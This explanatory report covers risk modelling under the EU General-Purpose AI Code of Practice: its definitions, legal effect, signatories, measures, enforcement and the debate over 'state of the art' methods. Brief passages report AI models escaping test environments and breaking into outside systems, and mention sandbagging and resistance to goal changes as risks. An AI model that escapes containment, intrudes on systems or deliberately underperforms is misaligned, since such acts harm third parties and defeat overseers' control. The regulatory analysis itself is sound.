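# Risk modelling under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: what is required, which methods exist and what they lack

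## What is a risk model, and what is the EU Code of Practice?

A risk model is an account of how a source of danger could lead to harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm would be. Nuclear engineers, aircraft makers and banks have used such models for decades, and regulators in several of these industries require them. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks that their models pose. One way to show that they have done so is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary rulebook. Developers who sign it commit to risk modelling, among other steps.

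*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as still in its infancy. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation with a stake in the field's growth, but they still point out gaps in existing work: published scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and published estimates mostly go no further than what an AI model can do.

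### Risk, hazard and harm

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. Most later work in safety engineering starts from some version of these. Describing a risk requires an answer to all three. "A terrorist might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen" is only a scenario. Until someone estimates its likelihood and consequences, nobody can compare it with anything else or decide how much to spend on preventing it.

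The legal definition is close to this. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition doesn't mention what can happen, but under the Code developers commit to writing down scenarios. Other fields use the word differently. In finance it may mean uncertainty about returns, and the management standard ISO 31000 defines it so that risk can be positive. Touzet and colleagues set that standard aside because it mainly concerns an organisation's own objectives, whereas the worry about advanced AI is mostly about people outside the company.

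A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a harm is damage that has happened. For example, an AI model's ability to find software flaws is a hazard, and a hospital's loss of its patient records to extortionists is a harm. For the hazard to lead to this harm, someone must want to attack, get access to the model, choose the hospital as a target and get past its defences, and the hospital must then fail to restore its systems in time. A risk scenario lays out these steps in order. When the steps involve an adversary who intends the damage, specialists usually call the work threat modelling, which is a branch of risk modelling.

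Capability tests measure the hazard end of the path. Suppose a new model solves 90% of the exercises in a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The model may add almost nothing to the damage criminals do if they can already hire people with the same skills cheaply, but it may add a great deal if a lack of skill was holding them back. The score would be the same in both cases. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output, because the scores leave out how attackers behave, which targets they pick and how the damage comes about. A benchmark is also an imperfect measure of capability, since one score usually reflects several abilities at once.

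A small example with invented numbers shows where such a score would enter. Ten criminal groups each attack large companies twice a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim €20 million. The expected damage is

10 groups × 2 attempts × 5% × €20 million = €20 million a year.

This is the baseline risk, the risk that would exist without the AI model in question. Now the model comes onto the market. It saves the groups time, so each makes three attempts a year, and it improves their methods, so one attempt in ten succeeds:

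10 groups × 3 attempts × 10% × €20 million = €60 million a year.

The €40 million difference is the uplift, the part of the risk that the AI model adds. Changing one factor at a time shows which factors the uplift comes from.

| Case | Attempts per group a year | Success rate | Expected damage a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 5% | €20 million | – |
| More attempts only | 3 | 5% | €30 million | €10 million |
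| Higher success only | 2 | 10% | €40 million | €20 million |
| Both | 3 | 10% | €60 million | €40 million |

The two effects add up to €30 million when calculated separately, but together they produce €40 million because the extra attempts also succeed more often. An analyst who tested only whether the model makes attacks more successful, and assumed that the number of attempts stayed the same, would therefore find only half of the uplift. The hacking benchmark is only weak evidence about the success rate, because a laboratory exercise differs from an attack on a company with a security team. It does not measure how many groups there are or what an outage costs, so those figures have to come from other sources.

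The baseline covers everything that attackers could use if this particular model did not exist, including rival AI models. A developer that releases the second model of a given strength may therefore cause little uplift even though the total risk is high. A single average also hides how severe individual attacks are. A loss of €20 million a year could mean one €20 million attack in a typical year or one €2 billion attack in a century, which is one reason analysts often work with probability distributions instead.

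Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" more broadly than the Code does. For them, it includes both building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity. In the Code, the term covers only mapping the paths to harm. Estimation is a separate duty, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists next to risk modelling.

### Which AI models the law covers

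The AI Act defines general-purpose AI models as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act classifies some general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk", and only their developers have the duties that lead to risk modelling.

A risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply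 as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. On that reading, the category changes as the most advanced models change, and it excludes defects that any small language model shares with the largest ones.

*Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the category. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations, or FLOP. These are elementary arithmetic steps on decimal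 numbers.

A developer can count training compute without testing anything, but compute is only an indirect guide to risk. It stands in for capability, which is a hazard rather than a risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* opens with a statement from the experts who drafted it. They had assumed that some 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, and they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In the July 2026 text, it was still 10^25.

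What providers of these models must do appears in the European Union's *Article 55*. There are four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
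- to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

Risk modelling falls under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but the article contains neither the term "risk modelling" nor the word "scenario". The statute requires providers to assess systemic risk but includes almost nothing on how to do so, and the detail is in the Code.

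### How the Code came about

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Thirteen of them wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil-society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chairs of the safety chapter spent nine months on the work. They went through three drafts and missed a May 2025 target, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The final version came out on 10 July 2025.

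The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter contains 10 of the Code's 12 commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Code's chairs described it as the product of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but also as the best framework of its kind in the world. They wanted it to be reviewed regularly, for example every two years.

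The statutory duties began on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code was published. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

### What a signature gives

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs commits to following the Code and can then cite its adherence as evidence that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, confirm that the Code is an adequate tool for this purpose (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the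 GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) also offers them streamlined compliance, with enforcement focused on whether they keep to the Code.

Providers may rely on the Code "to demonstrate compliance" with these duties, but only until a harmonised standard appears. Following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which European Union law reserves, for these duties, for harmonised standards. These are European standards that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one counts as compliant, as far as the standard covers the duty, and an authority that disagrees has to overturn the presumption. Accounts of the Code often overstate its legal effect. For instance, the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the Act's requirements.

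A signatory therefore gains a recognised way to argue that it complies with the law, but no guarantee that the argument will succeed. This may matter little in practice, because the Commission has declared the Code adequate and would find it awkward to tell a company that had followed every measure that it had still broken the law. Most disputes would probably be about whether the company had really followed the measures. Risk modelling leaves plenty of room for such disputes, since much of what the Code requires depends on judgement.

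A company that does not sign the Code must still show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it has to defend both its choice of method and how it applies that method.

### Who has signed

Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, at the start of August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 signatories to the whole Code. By 9 September 2026 there were 21, as eight were no longer listed and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. None of the eight, which included Accexible, Humane Technology and Lawise, was a prominent model developer. The list includes no explanation for the departures.

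Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were all still on the list of signatories in September. In October, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), on the news site Arab 48, named all of these but Amazon and IBM as examples of signatories. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much risk modelling the Code brings about, because many of the other signatories are much smaller firms, and a company with no model in the systemic-risk category does not produce any risk models as a result of signing.

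Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It announced this decision in July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission therefore lists it separately. xAI has to prove by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations, but it has made the same commitment on risk modelling as OpenAI and Google.

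Meta refused all three chapters. According to a summary in the business magazine Outlook Business, it said that the Code creates legal uncertainty for model developers and goes beyond the scope of the AI Act. The complaint about scope has some merit, since the Act contains little on method, but the Code adds no duty because developers can still meet the Act's general duty in other ways. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the September list, although this is weaker evidence of refusal than Meta's public statement. Any of these companies that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market owes the same assessment under Article 55 as a signatory, and must persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough.

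## What must a developer do to assess systemic risk under the Code?

Suppose a signatory has trained a model that is better at finding software flaws than any it has sold before, and wants to launch it in the EU. Before launch, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps. It must also send the AI Office a report. The Code's safety and security chapter describes the steps at length but leaves much of their content to the developer.

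The developer needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages systemic risk and which criteria it will use to accept or reject a risk. It must approve the Framework at least two weeks before launch and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. With a deadline this close to launch, a new signatory could already know its test results when it settles its criteria. A developer that changes an existing Framework must record what it changed and why, which makes late adjustments easier to spot. During training, the developer also runs quick tests at trigger points, such as a given amount of training compute, and assesses the model more fully if the results warrant it.

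### Identifying the risks

Under Measure 2.1, the developer searches for risks and adds four that every signatory must include. The search starts from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples of risks include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. For each possible risk, the developer considers its characteristics, such as whether it grows with the model's capabilities or would be hard to reverse, and what might cause it. Causes can include the model's tendencies, such as resistance to having its goals changed, and circumstances such as the number and motivation of people who might misuse it. The developer then keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition.

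The four specified risks stay on the list whatever the search turns up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model enables;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks that the model enables, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
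- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The Code's definitions of weapons and cyber offence risks refer to lower barriers for malicious actors and to greater potential impact. "Lower" here means lower than the barriers would otherwise have been, so these definitions already include the idea of uplift.

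Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, the developer might write one about criminals who extort a hospital and another about state hackers who shut down a power grid. The Code includes no template and no minimum number. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which should rule out a token scenario but doesn't settle how many to write. The choice of scenarios affects later steps, because the risk modelling has to build on them and the testers have to match the skills of the attackers in them. A developer that leaves out the power grid scenario may therefore never test whether the model could help to attack a grid.

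### Gathering the evidence

The analysis has five parts, which may overlap and which the developer may need to repeat. Three of them supply evidence.

Measure 3.1 covers information that doesn't depend on the specific model. The developer might search incident databases, read the research literature, interview experts or study what rival models can do. In the invented example of ten criminal groups attacking large companies, the number of groups and the cost of each attack would come from this step. Studying rival models would help establish the baseline.

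The Code is most detailed about tests of the model itself, which Measure 3.2 covers. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using the kinds of tools and extra training that a real attacker might use, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Their qualifications might be a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. If the developer searches early and still can't find qualified ones, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

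The third source of evidence is monitoring after launch, under Measure 3.5. The developer might collect user reports or look for traces of its model in known malware. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate legally against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

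The Code has an entire appendix on how to test a model, but its measure on risk modelling has three short points. A developer therefore gets far more guidance on measuring a hazard than on working out how it might lead to harm.

### Modelling and estimation are separate duties

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to use risk modelling methods that are at least state-of-the-art, to build on its scenarios and to take into account the information it has gathered. The glossary defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process aimed at "specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. A developer can do this without assigning a probability to any step.

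Under Measure 3.4, the developer must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using numbers, words or both. The Code's examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, a grid entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a single score such as "moderate" or "critical". The Future of Life Institute summarises the measure as a duty to "calculate" likelihood and severity, which suggests more arithmetic than the Code requires, since a developer can estimate both without producing a figure.

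To model the cyber risk, the developer describes a chain in which criminal groups start using the new AI model, attack more companies, get past more defences and cause more losses. To estimate the risk, the developer could calculate that expected damage rises from €20 million to €60 million a year, as in the earlier example, or it could write "moderate". Both answers fit the same chain. But "moderate" might have described the risk before launch equally well, and would then hide a threefold increase. Another developer may also use "moderate" for a different range of damage, and unless the developer defines its scale, nobody can check the word against what happens later.

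The developer must take its modelling, test results and incident data into account when it estimates the risk, but it doesn't have to derive the estimate from them. An analyst could map the steps in the chain carefully and then settle on "moderate" by overall judgement. The AI Office could object if the developer didn't justify that result, since the report must include a justification, but it couldn't object to the lack of a calculation.

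Measure 3.4 also leaves unclear whether the estimate should cover the total risk or only the risk the model adds. The Code refers throughout to risks "stemming from the model", which suggests the added risk. Even so, for the same situation, one developer could report a total risk of €60 million a year and another an added risk of €40 million a year, and both could argue that they had followed the measure.

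There is a reasonable case for letting developers estimate some risks in words rather than numbers. Loss of control, for example, has few past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a precise percentage could make a guess look like a measurement. According to the Code's preamble, the scientific data on some systemic risks don't yet permit a complete assessment. The case is weaker for many cyber attacks, because developers can use incident records to give at least a range. The Code also requires estimation methods to be "at least state-of-the-art", which could lead developers to use numbers, depending on how that phrase is interpreted.

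### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Measure 4.1, the developer uses systemic risk tiers to help decide whether the launch can go ahead. It defines the tiers itself in terms of what a model can do, and it may also build risk estimates into them but doesn't have to. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, while for other risks the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level that the model has reached. For example, a cyber tier might begin where a model can break into well-defended networks without human help.

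The developer must also explain how it bases its decisions on the tiers and why this keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The Code sets no numerical limit. The tiers are based on capabilities, so they mostly measure the hazard and, like benchmark scores, are a weak guide to damage. The developer must take its analysis into account when deciding, but it can approve a launch without comparing its estimate with any limit.

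The developer must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or users get round the safeguards. If the new model scores just below the example tier, the developer might therefore apply that tier's safeguards anyway. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but doesn't specify its size. A margin is hard to define for a verbal estimate, because nobody can say how far "moderate" lies below "critical".

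If the risks are acceptable, the developer may proceed. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before proceeding. Depending on what is necessary, it may have to cancel the launch, restrict access or recall a model already in use. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The rule also covers developing and using a model, so an unacceptable risk can oblige the developer to stop training a model or using it internally.

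Under the Code, a company may launch a model with dangerous capabilities if it can show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, was stricter in an interview in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

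The developer sets all this out in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time of launch. The Code has no approval step, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Measure 7.3 also requires a description of the modelling results, the risk estimates with a justification, and the assumptions about how people will use the model.

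The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. If the first estimate is far lower than the second, safety depends heavily on the safeguards, and the AI Office knows to examine them. If both estimates are "moderate", the comparison shows almost nothing about how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead with the launch, but it doesn't have to include the documentation under Measure 7.3. A model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the regulator sees the modelling results and estimates behind the decision to launch it.

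The public gets much less information, because Measure 10.2 requires the developer to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling results and risk estimates | Description of the results, the estimates and their justification | High-level description of the assessment results |
| Model tests | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per test | High-level description of the assessment results |
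| Safeguards | Description of all safeguards, including the limits of the safety measures | High-level description |
| What the developer may remove | Only what national security law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Timing | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No set deadline |

Outside researchers will often be unable to check an estimate, or even see it. The AI Office is much better placed to compare how different companies model the same risk.

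The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such reasons include new capabilities, new uses, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model from another developer. Most of these updates have no fixed deadline, but the developer should complete them within a reasonable time. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer".

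### Models that resemble earlier ones

That last category spares developers from repeating work on models that bring nothing new. Suppose that the developer also makes a smaller, cheaper version of its new model. It can compare this version with a "safe reference model", one that has already been through the full process with an acceptable result and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The smaller version qualifies for a given risk if three things are true:

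- the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario;
- the model scores no higher on benchmarks for general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences;
- no other known difference is likely to increase the risk materially.

For such a model, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators before or after launch, six-monthly updates or a public summary. It can also reuse earlier analysis that still applies. But it still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks to show that the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it left out.

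Any model that was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can also serve as a reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have had a risk assessment under the Code. This will matter less as developers build models more capable than those of mid-2025, since a more capable model can't normally qualify by comparison with an older one.

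### Breaking the Code and breaking the law

A signatory that skips a measure breaks its commitment to follow the Code but doesn't necessarily break the AI Act. The Commission can impose fines only under the Act, so it would have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company that writes too few risk scenarios might fall short of Measure 2.2 and still argue that its assessment as a whole was adequate.

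Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself under Article 92 (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It can also order a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report.

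The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A company can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information, even if its risk assessment was sound. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) cites Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

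WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued for more urgency, telling Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with the reports it receives. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would leave it short of 100 even if all of them worked on safety.

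### The first enforcement steps

The Commission probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

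Euractiv also reported on the requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests, and that some providers didn't receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. She didn't name the recipients then, but in October she told dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. Risk modelling is not on that list, although the Article 55 questions may have touched on it.

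A second round concerned specific incidents. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The article dates the replies to 24 November.

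In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some news reports had already called this an investigation in October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission had not fined either company.

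Any such case would depend partly on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers say that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the rules would apply only after the escape, too late for an assessment meant to prevent it. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development.

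Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life and to continuing development only if the risks are acceptable. If a court held that the Act's research exemption covered the tests, the Commission could still argue that the two companies had broken their commitments under the Code, but it couldn't fine them for that alone.

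## What counts as the state of the art, and who decides?

The Code requires signatories to model risks with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but it doesn't name any. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the safety chapter as an outline of "concrete state-of-the-art practices", which is a fair description of the security appendix, where details such as 256-bit encryption are specified. For risk modelling, each developer has to work out what "state-of-the-art" means, and the AI Office then has to decide whether it agrees.

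### Three levels of practice

The glossary, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, ranks methods on three levels. The lowest is best practice, the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time. The second is the state of the art, which covers methods at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" that surpass best practice. The highest is "more innovative" methods, which go beyond the state of the art but which the glossary does not define. An "appropriate" method, one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, can come from any level.

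The Code applies different standards to different tasks:

| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | State of the art |
| Risk scenarios | Appropriate |
| Model evaluations | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling | At least state of the art |
| Risk estimation | At least state of the art |
| Safety margin | Appropriate |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate |
| Monitoring after launch | Appropriate |

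A developer's scenarios may therefore follow common industry practice, but the modelling that builds on them has to go further. If every large developer described a cyber attack in a single paragraph and regarded that as the best approach, such descriptions would be best practice and might be enough for the scenarios. But a developer that only matched its competitors' modelling would not meet the requirement for modelling.

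Read literally, the definition means that if every developer adopted the best published method, that method would become best practice and would no longer be state of the art, even if nobody had invented a better one. Developers would then have to use a method that doesn't exist. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, so the AI Office would presumably accept the best method available.

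### When a simpler method is enough

The Code's first recital, an introductory passage that helps interpret the rest, leaves some room for simpler methods. It says appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. For instance, if a model can't answer basic chemistry questions, a simple test might be enough to rule out that it helps anyone build a chemical weapon. This could save a lot of work on the four specified risks, which every signatory has to analyse.

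"Conclusively" is a demanding standard, however, because a poor score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. The exception therefore probably won't help developers of the most capable models much. It is also unclear whether a recital about appropriate measures can relax Measure 3.3, which requires state-of-the-art modelling without any exception.

Another recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, particularly in how detailed the documents and reports are. A provider could therefore write less about a smaller risk, but the recital doesn't expressly allow a weaker method for assessing it. In a further recital, signatories agree that a more efficient approach should count as an advance in the state of the art if a provider can show that it gives equal or better safety.

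Measure 10.1 requires a developer to keep track of its reasons for relying on whichever method it picks. The AI Office sees this record only if it asks, and the developer can wait until then to compile it. The measure doesn't require developers to explain why they rejected other methods, but the AI Office would probably want to know.

### Who could settle the question

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods count as state of the art or how to settle competing claims. The AI Office is the obvious candidate to decide. In a 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Siméon Campos said he expected the Office to "update every now and then" what "state of the art" means. The chairs of the safety chapter also asked the Office for continuing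 guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Such guidance would matter because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, could also help decide what counts as the state of the art. According to MLex's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year before it gained its full powers. Those alerts concern AI models, whereas a ruling on the state of the art would concern methods. But the panel can also influence risk modelling. Under Measure 2.1, developers searching for risks must take into account relevant information that the panel or the AI Office has sent them or published. Measure 3.3 requires them to consider it again in their modelling, so signatories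 would find it hard to ignore a model of a biological attack if the panel published one.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. The studies mostly address which AI models belong in the legal categories, such as the systemic-risk category, and don't set out how to model the path to harm. For example, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes classifying models by their harmful behaviour in tests as well as by their capabilities. The editors present the studies as the experts' opinions and acknowledge that there is no clear scientific consensus yet on these issues.

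Standards bodies such as CEN-CENELEC would normally supply the technical detail, but this can take years, as the think tank interface explains in *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A standard could make it much clearer which methods are good enough, but it might fall behind the research between revisions.

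### The Oxford and Future Society proposal

The memo by Eder and colleagues is a joint project of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Its 17 authors include Marta Ziosi, one of the chairs who led the drafting of the Code, and Henry Papadatos, a co-author of the risk modelling paper by Touzet and colleagues. Experts on AI and other high-risk fields discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025.

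Under the glossary, best practice depends on what providers accept, and the state of the art has to go beyond best practice. The argument is that acceptance by providers therefore can't make a method state of the art, and that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, has to validate it. Anyone, including a provider, can propose a new method, but the claim that it is state of the art needs solid support, for example from peer review, independent reproduction or expert elicitation (a structured procedure for collecting specialists' judgements).

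This is a sensible reading, but the text doesn't compel it. The glossary refers to the forefront of research and technology and doesn't mention validation. A developer could argue that its own unpublished method is the forefront because nobody outside the company has anything as good. Eder and colleagues would test such claims against three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- **Availability:** providers must be able to adopt the method in practice. Partial disclosure may be enough if publishing the whole method would create a security risk.
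- **Proportionality:** the method should offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden. When risks are high or uncertain, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding methods, even if they cost more.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts must be able to check the claim. This requires transparent documentation and, if the claim rests on tests, reproducible results.

The developer with the secret method would fail on verifiability unless it let outsiders examine the method.

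The memo also proposes a procedure that begins with monitoring to find gaps in current practice, for example after a new risk has emerged. Anyone, including companies and academics, can then develop a method to fill the gap and send the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office judges the method against the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art. If two developers made rival claims, the AI Office would decide between them at this point.

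The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) lists five things the AI Office should do to make this work:

- issue guidance, for example on how to judge whether a method is effective;
- set up secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence;
- give the Scientific Panel a formal role in advising on disputed claims;
- collect regular advice from existing networks of experts;
- keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

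According to The Future Society, providers for now learn what counts as state of the art through channels such as the Signatory Taskforce. With the register, everyone else would learn this too.

The criteria are harder to apply to risk modelling than to model evaluation. For example, one developer might describe an attack on a hospital in detail and rate the risk "moderate", while another might use estimates from 20 security experts to assign a probability to each step. Both methods are available. The second is easier to verify because a reader can challenge each number, but it costs more, so someone would have to show that it works better.

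Testers can show that a new evaluation method brings out abilities that the old one missed, but no comparable check exists for an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Peer review and expert elicitation may show only that specialists find a method for making such estimates convincing, and specialists can share the same mistaken assumptions. Specialists usually have less to gain from a lenient method than providers do, but the field is so small that they may be judging their own work or that of close colleagues.

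The memo is only a proposal, and the AI Office doesn't have to adopt it.

### Could an outside paper bind a company?

If people outside the companies can advance the state of the art, they may also be able to raise the standard those companies must meet. Jan and Charbel (2025) argued in a November post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that if a researcher improves the state of the art, the Code "in theory" requires companies to use that researcher's paper. They also argued that the AI Office should block the release of models from companies that don't comply.

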